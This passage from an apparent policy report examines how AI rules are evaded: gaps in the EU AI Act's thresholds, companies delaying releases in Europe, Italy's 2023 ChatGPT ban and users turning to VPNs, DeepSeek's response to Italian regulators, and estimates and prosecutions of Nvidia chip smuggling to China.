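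But the threshold only creates a presumption. Under Article 51, the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it must update the threshold when technology changes. A provider whose model exceeds the threshold has at most two weeks to notify the Commission, and may argue that the model is less capable than its compute suggests.

All this depends on someone knowing how much compute a developer used. Uuk reports that three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, warned EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties are based on what providers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims. A false declaration would break the law, but without checks it might be easier than any of the lawful ways to avoid the rules.

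The rule on modified models leaves a larger gap. If a developer used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model, another company could use up to 10^25 FLOP to modify it without taking on a provider's duties. The European Commission set the limit high so that ordinary businesses could adapt models freely, and it expects most fine-tuning to fall below it. But the limit depends only on the amount of computation used, whatever the purpose of the change, so a company that fine-tuned a model to weaken its refusals would probably stay well below it.

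The open-source exemption matters less for safety than its name suggests. Article 53 spares the provider of an open model from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The provider must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the provider charges for the model or if the model has systemic risk. A company could misuse the exemption to avoid paperwork by publishing a model that almost no one else can afford to run, which would give others little benefit, but it could not lawfully use it to avoid the safety duties on a leading model.

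California's compute threshold for frontier developers is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A developer that used 5 × 10^25 FLOP would have to notify the EU but would not be a frontier developer in California. California's fuller duties, such as publishing a safety framework, also depend on revenue, so a start-up with billions from investors but few sales could train one of the world's strongest models without taking on those duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses both compute and revenue as criteria. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, observes that governments increasingly agree on the outline of such laws but still disagree on definitions and scope.

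### What companies withheld from Europe

Companies have often blamed European law when a product arrived late. In January, Fortune (2025) published a warning that the EU and the UK were falling behind because of their rules. OpenAI's video generator Sora was unavailable in both, and the article also listed delays to Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, and AI features from Meta and Apple. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) had already noted that the laws discussed in connection with such delays differed by company: the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, for Apple; the AI Act for OpenAI; and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) for Meta.

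*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the research organisation GovAI (Centre for the Governance of AI), gives a better idea of how common delays are than a list of late products does. It covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared release dates in the US, the EU and the UK, and used public sources to judge why a model had come late or not at all.

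The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU (about 41) and 7% in the UK (about 26). The study's total of 68 cases therefore appears to count the two markets separately. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 mainly to regulation. Nine others seem to have had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing capacity, missing language support or an unfinished product.

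The companies made 375 releases and could have delayed or withheld each one in two markets, which gives 750 opportunities. In 56 of these, or about 7.5%, they probably delayed or withheld the model mainly because of regulation. This is enough to matter to European businesses, but far from a general withdrawal.

The most capable models were rarely delayed or withheld. The UK never had to wait for the model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European developers could still build the model into their own products from the first day, because Anthropic opened its programming interface in the EU and the US at the same time. Meta delayed or withheld a larger share of its releases than the other companies did, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

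Data protection law appears to have been the main obstacle, especially where companies had trained models on personal data. Models that handled images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text-only models. The UK kept broadly the same data protection law when it left the EU, so differences in the law's wording don't easily explain why the EU had more delays. GovAI points to tougher enforcement in the EU and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If that is right, regulators could prevent some delays by answering companies' questions sooner, without weakening the rules.

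Delays became less common over time, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. Companies may have become better at compliance, and regulators had clarified some of the law. But several of the newest models, including Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5 Cyber, went only to selected organisations, so there was no public release to delay.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases, despite the earlier talk about OpenAI. It is too early to conclude that the Act has no such effect, because the duties on general-purpose models applied for only the last ten months of the study and the Commission could not yet issue fines. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) also reports that the researchers cautioned about this finding.

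The dataset also covers only four American companies, so it shows nothing about Chinese or European developers, or about Apple and Microsoft. The work has not gone through formal peer review. Causes are hard to judge from public sources, because a company that wants lighter rules has a reason to blame regulators for a delay that was partly its own fault, and another might keep quiet about a legal problem.

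Using the US as the baseline hides some effects completely. If European law led a company to postpone a launch everywhere, the model would have reached the US and Europe on the same day and GovAI would have recorded no delay. GovAI would also have recorded no delay if the company changed the model for all its customers, as the Brussels effect would predict.

Whether a delay made anyone safer depends on the harm. While a company waited, Europeans whose personal data it did not process were better protected, but a fraudster or hacker elsewhere could still use the American release against people in Europe. The delays also held back some products meant to protect people. Meta left the EU, the UK, Texas and Illinois out of a test of facial recognition for verifying identity, and one of its executives said that European regulation can slow the launch of safety tools, according to Taylor Wessing.

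*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes John Lidiard, who worked on the GovAI study, asking policymakers to consider delays as one factor when they design AI rules. The evidence supports this modest position better than the claim that regulation is cutting Europe off from AI.

Another response, releasing a model without all the required paperwork, has become visible since the Commission gained the power to fine. On 7 August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that it had found 39 summaries of training data and thought about 20 were missing. OpenAI had published one for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Some providers may have been late, or may disagree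 with the lab about which models need a summary. But a company that expects little enforcement can keep its European customers without fully complying, which costs it less than withdrawing.

### Do strict rules drive developers out?

Withholding a product is much easier than moving a company. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* that strict rules do serious damage. It reports that Meta spent 590,000 engineering hours complying with the Digital Markets Act, a year's work for 355 engineers, and that Microsoft delayed its AI assistant in Europe because it was unsure what the law required. ITIF says such burdens take engineers away from research while Chinese competitors face nothing comparable at home.

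The costs may well be real, but they come from a competition law and are a poor guide to what an AI safety rule would cost. ITIF also notes that the world market share of language models from China rose from 3% to 13% in the two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The largest gains were in developing countries, where EU law has less influence, and R1's low cost explains them at least as well as EU law does. Abiri describes binding Chinese rules, which contradict the claim that Chinese companies have no comparable burden.

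ITIF names a company that delayed a product but none that moved its headquarters or laboratories to escape a rule. Fortune's list is also of products that were late or missing in Europe, not of developers that left. We should expect this, since under the Act a company that moved from Paris to Dubai would still have to comply to serve its French customers.

The lack of prominent departures is only weak evidence that rules do not affect where companies work. The four companies in GovAI's study are American, so the EU had few headquarters to lose. Starting a company in San Francisco instead of Berlin does not count as a relocation, and a company can train its next model in another country without announcing a move.

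A rule adopted by the United States would be a more serious test, because leading developers are headquartered there and might want to leave if Congress passed strict safety laws. Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, argues in *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* that the government could stop them from leaving. Redwood also says that companies have already used the prospect of relocation as leverage against regulation.

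It argues that a company would have to take chips, staff, money and model weights with it to escape American control. Moving an advanced AI chip abroad counts as an export even if its owner never sells it, so the president could use export controls to forbid the move. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to block transactions that have a foreign element in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Redwood expects the act to cover transfers of money and weights. The president could use either measure without a vote in Congress, and violators could face prison.

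A leading developer would find it almost impossible to leave the United States secretly. Redwood notes that chip smugglers often work in batches of a few thousand, whereas the developer would have to move millions of chips and hundreds or thousands of employees. Leaving the chips behind would not help much, because replacements would be hard to get. Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States, and the government could press chipmakers to refuse new orders by threatening to cut off their access to American equipment and software. The company would also lose its American investors and any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the United States.

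One objection is that the US government has recently been fairly relaxed about chip exports. Redwood replies that American companies profit from selling chips, while a developer's departure would bring the country little benefit and be hard to reverse. It also expects the government to act even if the company chose an allied country, since the United States has pressed allies before, for example to enforce chip controls against China. Another objection concerns the court ruling against President Trump's tariffs. Redwood considers that case different because a tariff is a tax, while an export ban is a restriction.

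These replies are reasonable, but they predict how a president would behave in a situation that has not arisen. A president who opposed a safety law might be less eager to stop companies from leaving to escape it. Redwood admits it found no good estimates of where each developer's computing capacity is, so a company with large foreign data centres might be freer to leave than Redwood assumes.

A gradual shift would also be harder to stop than a sudden departure. Redwood thinks the government would resist a gradual shift too, but accepts that individuals could probably leave with their own money. It doubts they would remember enough to compete with the companies they left. Redwood may be right about the first year or two, but with enough foreign funding and chips they might catch up later.

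Redwood's argument also does not apply to smaller jurisdictions. Export controls do not stop a company from moving from California to Texas, and the EU has no comparable power over American developers. A state or a foreign government has to rely mainly on the value of its market.

If Redwood is right, a company's threat to leave should carry little weight in a debate about federal safety rules. The rules could bind developers already in the United States, and the main way around them would be development by companies based elsewhere from the start.

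### An order from the home government

Anthropic's brief suspension of two models in June 2026 shows how much control a home government can have over an AI company. GovAI reports that US export controls led Anthropic to pull Fable, which was widely available, and the version of Mythos it offered to approved organisations.

The European delays that GovAI recorded affected models that were not yet available there, whereas Anthropic withdrew two models that customers were already using. It could do this quickly because both were hosted. An American company can avoid a European rule by giving up the European market, but Anthropic could not avoid the order this way.

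GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now limit Europeans' access to leading models more than European regulation does. It bases this judgement on a few recent events, and the suspension was too brief to show whether the order prevented any misuse. The order worked only because of where Anthropic is based and how it supplies its models. A similar order could not have withdrawn GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

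## Natural experiments: what users did when a service was blocked

A provider can withdraw a hosted model within hours, but its customers may look for other ways to access it. Most of the evidence of how they respond comes from Italy, which lost ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023. On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority acted against OpenAI, arguing that the company had no legal basis for the mass collection and storage of personal data to train its models. OpenAI switched off access for users in Italy and restored it on 28 April, after addressing the authority's concerns.

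### How to measure the effect of a block

Simply comparing Italians before and during the ban would be misleading because other things changed at the same time. For example, Good Friday fell a week after the ban began, and people work less around Easter.

Researchers handle this with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose Italian programmers completed 100 tasks a week before the ban and 90 during it, while French programmers, who kept ChatGPT, went from 100 to 96. The French figures suggest Italians would have completed 4 fewer tasks anyway, so the estimated effect of the ban is a loss of 6 tasks a week. This works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the ban. Researchers can't observe that, but they can check whether the groups followed the same trend in the weeks before the ban.

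When no single country is similar enough to Italy to serve as a comparison, researchers can use the synthetic control method. They combine data from several countries into a composite that closely matches Italy before the ban, then treat any later gap between the two as the ban's effect.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues explain in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* why the Italian ban suits these methods. Regulators gave no warning, the ban applied only in Italy, and many Italians already used ChatGPT. Everyone in Italy lost the service on the same day. The effects of adopting a new tool are harder to study, because people who start early may also be more skilled or more motivated.

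### Three studies of one ban

The best-known result comes from Kreitmeir and Raschky's *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which appeared while Italy's ban was still in force. They compared Italian, Austrian and French users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Using data on over 8,000 users, they reported that Italian output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban began, then recovered.

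The 50% drop applies only to releases, which are packaged versions of a program that other people can install. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the average chance of publishing a release was about 2.4% a day. The ban lowered it by about 1.2 percentage points, or 12 fewer releases a day for every 1,000 developers. Other measures of these users' activity did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for users who listed no organisation.

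The two economists replaced this paper a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers over 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. It compares Monday to Thursday before the ban with the same four days after it. Releases are no longer a separate headline measure. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant change in the overall quantity or quality of Italian output, although Italians became less likely to close issues (bug reports or requests for improvements).

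Kreitmeir and Raschky found that less experienced users, those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later, were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days of the ban. Project owners also accepted more of these users' suggested changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not recognise, but accept that ChatGPT might simply have distracted them.

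*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the ban over a longer period, from eight weeks before it to four weeks after it. The study followed 88,022 GitHub users, matching Italians with French and Portuguese users who had similar profiles and habits. The matched groups' trends did not differ significantly in the weeks before the ban. During the ban, the Italians' productivity, measured by new projects, changes to code and proposed changes, fell by 6.4%. It fell by 15.2% among the least experienced quarter of users and did not change significantly among the others.

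| Study | Users | Period under the ban | All users | Newer users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | Over 8,000 | Two business days | Releases down about 50% among users with an organisation | No significant fall |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 version | Over 36,000 | Four business days | No significant change in output | About 10% more likely to produce something for two days |
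| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | Four weeks | Down 6.4% | Down 15.2% |

The later studies disagree about beginners, and Bonabi and colleagues think the main reason is that four days are too short to judge software work. The short period cannot fully explain the disagreement, because they still found a fall of 8.7% across all users in the first week alone, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found no significant change.

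Part of the disagreement may come from how each study measures output. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly recorded whether a user did anything productive on a given day. A programmer who made ten changes on the Monday before the ban and five on the Monday after would count as active on both days. Bonabi and colleagues counted the changes, so they would have recorded a 50% drop. The studies also use different comparison countries and different definitions of a beginner.

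We should therefore drop the claim that the ban halved output. A modest fall in the volume of public code is plausible, but we don't know whether beginners gained or lost. The studies also leave out private projects, where programmers do much of their paid work.

Kreitmeir and Raschky's original explanation of the recovery is also doubtful. They suggested that output fell while people looked for a way around the ban and recovered once they found one. In the larger sample there was no overall fall to recover from. Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates do not show a steady recovery either. Productivity was about 8% lower in the first week, almost normal in the third, and about 7% lower again in the fourth. These estimates are imprecise, but if most people had found a way around the ban within days, we would not expect productivity to fall again in the fourth week.

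### Did people get around the ban?

A virtual private network (VPN) sends a person's internet traffic through a server elsewhere, so a website may treat an Italian visitor as foreign. Kreitmeir and Raschky used synthetic control in both versions of their work to compare interest in VPNs in Italy and other EU countries. On Monday 3 April, the first working day of the ban, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52.2 percentage points. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points across the working week.

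Google reports searches on a relative scale for each country and period, so the figure means that interest in VPNs was much higher than usual, not that half of Italy's searches were for VPNs or that half of its ChatGPT users had turned to them. Bonabi and colleagues report that searches returned to their earlier level once the ban ended, so the ban probably caused the increase.

But a search for a VPN doesn't prove that the person used one to get around the block. They might have read about VPNs in the news, failed to get one working, or used one for something else. Kreitmeir and Raschky think searches faded because people had found what they needed, but some may have given up. Search data can also miss people who got around the block, because someone who already had a VPN did not need to look for one.

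Data on Tor, a network that hides where its users are, come closer to measuring behaviour because they record the use of a circumvention tool. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no measurable rise in ordinary Tor use, but the number of Italians connecting through Tor's unlisted relays rose by about 9% during the week. The data do not show whether these people used Tor to reach ChatGPT, and Tor users are a small and unusual group. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily figures for VPN use.

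Could we instead infer the amount of evasion from the fall in productivity? Let u be the share of programmers who used ChatGPT before the ban, c the share of those users who got around it, and d the fall in output for a user who really lost access. If the people who got around the ban lost no output, the average fall across all programmers is

u × (1 − c) × d

Suppose that 40% of programmers used ChatGPT. If 20% of those users got around the ban and the rest lost 20% of their output, the average fall across all programmers would be 6.4%, which matches Bonabi and colleagues' estimate. The average would be the same if 60% of users got around the ban and the rest lost 40% of their output, so the productivity data fit both cases equally well.

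Bonabi and colleagues tried to limit this problem by studying the first week separately, assuming that few people would have had time to adopt a VPN. Their estimate for that week was close to the one for the whole month, so they concluded that VPNs had not distorted their results much. This check is weaker than it looks because Kreitmeir and Raschky's search data peaked on the first working day, so some people may have got around the ban almost at once.

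Many people still seem to have lost access. Bonabi and colleagues found that output changed, which should not have happened if everyone had switched to a VPN without trouble. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so an employee might have been able to use ChatGPT at home but not in the office.

Investors also seem to have expected the ban to hurt businesses. Italian companies in the industries most exposed to generative AI returned 8.7% less than similar European stocks during the month, according to a summary from Washington University in St. Louis of a study by Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues. Newer and smaller companies did worse than larger, established ones. Because share prices reflect expectations, the losses may partly reflect fear of further regulation as well as the month without ChatGPT. Bertomeu presents them as a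 warning to regulators who act without consultation or a careful study of costs and benefits. The study provides evidence of the ban's costs but does not measure what Italians gained in privacy.

It is also unclear how the results would carry over to a longer ban. People might work harder to get around a ban they expected to last, and *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) detected more ChatGPT use in scientific preprints from countries that OpenAI excludes than from those it serves. But some people do not bother even when circumvention is easy. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper cites a field experiment in which researchers gave Chinese internet users tools to get past censorship. Access alone did not increase the users' demand for less censored information, but access combined with encouragement to look for it did.

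### Switching to another tool

Blocked users can also turn to a different service. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude, both rival chatbots, remained accessible during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues disagree, saying that both launched in Europe after the ban, Bard in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. If they are right, Italians had no well-known general chatbot to switch to lawfully.

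Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as they type. To test whether they switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues divided projects by whether Copilot fully supported their programming languages. Productivity fell by 5.2% in projects with full support and by 8.5% in the others. We would expect this pattern if some programmers had switched, but the difference is small compared with the margin of error, and Bonabi and colleagues found no evidence of substantial switching.

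A similar ban today would probably disrupt work less, because users could switch to many other hosted and open-weight models. The ban would also be less effective if it was meant to keep people away from a capability that several models share. A privacy regulator might accept users switching if the alternative handled personal data lawfully.

### When the provider responds

Italy banned ChatGPT mainly because of the data OpenAI had collected for training, which could include information about people who had never used ChatGPT. Even if every Italian had obeyed the ban, OpenAI would still have held that data. The ban could address the complaint only by pressuring OpenAI, which responded within a month.

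Users who got around the ban weakened that pressure, but probably not by much. Suppose a block would cost a company €10 million in lost business if everybody obeyed it. If 30% of that business continues through VPNs, the company still loses €7 million, so it is better off meeting the regulator's demands if doing so costs less than that. A block that many users evade can therefore still change what a provider does, and any change to the service also benefits the people who used a VPN.

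The studies of programmers and share prices measure how much the ban hurt people who wanted to use ChatGPT, not whether OpenAI's response made Italians' data much safer.

The same authority had less success with the Chinese company DeepSeek. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. According to the authority's formal order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (Garante, 2025), the company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, did not plan to, and was not subject to EU data protection law. It added that it had removed its app from Italian app stores.

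The removal affected new users more than existing ones. ThePrint reported at the time that people who had already downloaded the app could apparently still use it, and that it remained available in other EU countries. When the authority checked on 30 January, DeepSeek's website still worked in Italy. The site warned that registration might be difficult because of cyberattacks, but people with accounts could log in without a workaround.

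The authority rejected DeepSeek's claim that EU law did not apply, because the company was offering its service to people in Italy. It found that DeepSeek had not properly explained how it used personal data, was storing that data in China without the required safeguards, and had no representative in the EU. It ordered the company to stop processing the data of people in Italy, effective on receipt of the order.

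The website check took place on the day of the order, so it does not show that DeepSeek ignored the order. The authority's findings also do not show how many people were using the service or what they did afterwards. They do show that DeepSeek first responded by removing its app in Italy, without accepting the law behind the authority's questions. OpenAI also withdrew from Italy at first, but then addressed the authority's concerns and returned.

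DeepSeek was more forthcoming in a separate case brought by AGCM, Italy's competition authority, about its chatbot's false answers, or hallucinations. The company told AGCM that it was working to reduce them by improving its training data and using technical measures, including a method that lets the model consult outside sources before it replies. AGCM appears to have closed the case by accepting commitments from DeepSeek. A company that denies one regulator's authority may still cooperate with another, perhaps because the second asks for something easier to provide.

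DeepSeek's models are also open-weight, so Italians can run them without the company's website or app. People who do this send DeepSeek no personal data, which is largely what the data protection authority wanted. But the model can still give them false answers, and they will not see any warning DeepSeek adds to its own app.

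## Trade data and prosecutions: chips that reached China despite export controls

Access to advanced AI chips is easier for a government to control than access to an open-weight model such as DeepSeek's, because few countries can make the chips. The United States has restricted sales of the best ones to China since October 2022. Companies, courts and customs offices keep records of chips, so researchers can estimate the amount of evasion, which is rarely possible for other restrictions on AI.

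The export controls are security rules rather than safety rules. The US government wants to stop the chips from strengthening China's military, but does not object to American companies using them for the same work. Still, the controls share the main weakness of a unilateral safety rule, because the people they are meant to restrict do not accept their aim. China does not help enforce them. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report from the research organisation Epoch AI, says that selling the restricted chips is legal there.

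In other ways, chips are an easy case for enforcement. They are expensive physical goods, one American company designs most of the chips that smugglers want, and violators can go to prison. People would probably evade a safety rule more often if it carried lighter penalties and covered something they could send over the internet.

### Limits and the chips built to fit them

The first controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculation speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, could no longer sell its A100 in China, so it designed the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers. These calculated about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. Customers in China bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in a year, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by the newsletter ChinaTalk to count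 every chip that China can use.

The US government closed that gap in October 2023. As Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, the new rules replaced the limit on data exchange with one on performance density, a chip's computing power relative to its size. They also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries, because buyers had been getting chips through intermediaries in other countries. Exporters had to notify the government before selling some chips that fell just below the limit.

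Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, when the US began to require a licence for that chip too. The US lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

By ChinaTalk's figures, China legally obtained about 378,000 H100-equivalents in the form of A800, H800 and H20 chips. That number understates the value of the H20, whose very fast memory makes it arguably better than an H100 at inference (running a finished model for users), according to ChinaTalk. The H20 is much weaker at training new models. The limits therefore changed what Chinese developers could lawfully buy, although Nvidia found chips it could sell under each set of limits.

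Since then, US policy has moved towards both tighter and looser controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere. Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided". The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) reports that on the same day the Justice Department revealed a case against people accused of smuggling Nvidia chips, including H200s, to China.

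The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs the controls, last tightened them on 16 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the rule as saying that these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Companies with headquarters in the US are exempt if they report their shipments. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also introduces a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

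The November rule took effect three days later, more than four years after the first controls. Until then, an American exporter could send the chips to a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, as long as the buyer did not belong to a Chinese company and the exporter did not know the chips would go on to China.

### Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling

Nobody records the whole illegal trade, so any estimate has to extrapolate from known cases. Epoch AI collected indictments and news investigations from 2024 and 2025 that described chips leaving the lawful supply chain or going missing. It excluded attempts known to have failed. The allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, since many were faster than an H100.

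Two cases account for almost 90% of that total. The larger, at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, concerns servers from the US company Super Micro. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. According to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch AI cites, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. The missing chips did not necessarily go to China, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

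Epoch AI therefore reduces the total before adding anything for undetected smuggling. It assumes that China received between half and all of the Super Micro servers and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It also assumes that reports of this kind are about 80% accurate overall.

The assumption that makes the most difference is the detection rate, the share of all diverted chips that has come to public attention. Epoch AI puts it at about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a footnote. The 25% estimate draws on research into tax evasion, where the authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33%. Epoch AI expects a higher rate than for some other illegal trades because investigators who catch a smuggler can often reconstruct earlier shipments.

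Known cases total 282,000 H100-equivalents. Before any other discount, that would imply an overall total of 353,000 if 80% had been detected, and 2.8 million if only 10% had. The evidence does not show which total is closer. Detection rates for tax evasion and fraud may be poor guides to the rate for chip smuggling, which a few large cases could change considerably.

Epoch AI used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain number and records the total. The median was 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. A hand calculation roughly reproduces this result. Adding three quarters of the Super Micro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure (both midpoints of the assumed ranges) and all of the smaller cases gives about 191,000 H100-equivalents. Subtracting a fifth for inaccurate reports and dividing by a detection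 rate of 25% brings the total to about 612,000.

Epoch AI also made a second estimate, based on the number of sellers in China. Journalists can find these sellers because the sellers need to find customers. Epoch AI assumed that there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024 and between 20 and 200 in 2025. It assumed that each usually handled between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and that together they handled about 82% of the smuggled chips. If 75 sellers each handled 1,600 chips a year, for example, the total number of smuggled chips would be about 146,000 a year.

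This resale estimate came to 700,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI combined the two simulations, giving more weight to the one based on diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined estimate has a median of 660,000 and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of the computing capacity inside China and 3% of the world's. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would make up most of the capacity inside China.

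The two methods agree fairly well, which is encouraging, but their ranges are so wide that a large disagreement was unlikely. Their evidence may also overlap, since some of the chips that journalists saw on sale in China may have been the ones in the Super Micro case.

### Other estimates and the trade records

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, whose sellers claimed a total stock equal to about 100,000 H100s. It called these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can easily claim to have chips that do not exist.

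ChinaTalk estimated that 452,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with an interval from 194,000 to 1.3 million. Epoch AI's figure is higher mainly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the smuggled chips were new, fast models. The estimates are closer when measured in number of chips, with 466,000 in Epoch AI's estimate and 378,000 in a total it compiled from the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures.

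The three estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI based much of its resale estimate on the CNAS model. All three also depend on what prosecutors and journalists happen to have found. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000, because the Super Micro case became public.

Trade statistics provide more independent evidence of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If the servers missing from Malaysia's records had as much computing power per dollar as those in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent computing power equal to about 180,000 H100s.

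But the gap does not prove smuggling. Two countries' trade figures often differ for ordinary reasons, for example when goods pass through a third place and the two customs offices record different trading partners. Some of the servers may not have contained restricted chips. Adding the gap to the known cases could also count some servers twice.

A surge in Taiwan's exports to Malaysia is even harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware reported that Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems there in March 2025, up 366% on a year earlier. Smuggling could have contributed, but so could data centre construction in Malaysia.

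C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, looked for individual transactions and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 diverted shipments to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. These shipments equal less than half a per cent of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the records named.

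The university purchases totalled only 56 chips, compared with hundreds of thousands in the other estimates, but most of the buyers had ties to China's government and defence industry. Fifty-six chips are far too few to train a leading model, but they may be enough to run one for a military research project, which is the kind of use the controls are meant to prevent.

### The prosecutions

Most of the money in these cases is alleged in indictments and has not been admitted in guilty pleas. Megaspeed has not been indicted.

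| Case | Quantity at issue | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers, US | $2.5 billion of servers, at least $510 million of them allegedly diverted within weeks | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Greg Lui, US | Over $300 million of servers | Arrested and charged |
| Haochun Hsu and Hao Global, US | At least $160 million of chips, including attempted exports | Guilty pleas |
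| Nine defendants, Taiwan | 74 servers allegedly sent to China, 56 seized | Indicted |
| Megaspeed, Singapore | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Under investigation in the US, no charges announced |

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro: co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, Taiwan-based manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and contractor Ting-Wei Sun. A company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors gave a specific value for only part of what reached China, at least $510 million in the spring of 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*. They allege most of the other servers went there too.

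Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His sentencing is due on 8 September 2027. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027, and that Chang remains at large. Sun's plea establishes that a conspiracy existed, but not that Liaw or Chang took part in it. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro.

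Lui, who owns a computer company in California, faces charges of conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering. Prosecutors say that he and others had been sending servers to China since 2023, according to NDTV Profit. His case does not appear in the list Epoch AI published in April 2026. If the charges are true, over $300 million of the trade was still unknown to the public when that list came out.

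Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department said they and others had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to Real America's Voice's *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*. The department revealed the case on the day of Trump's H200 decision. Prosecutors also charged two other men in the operation.

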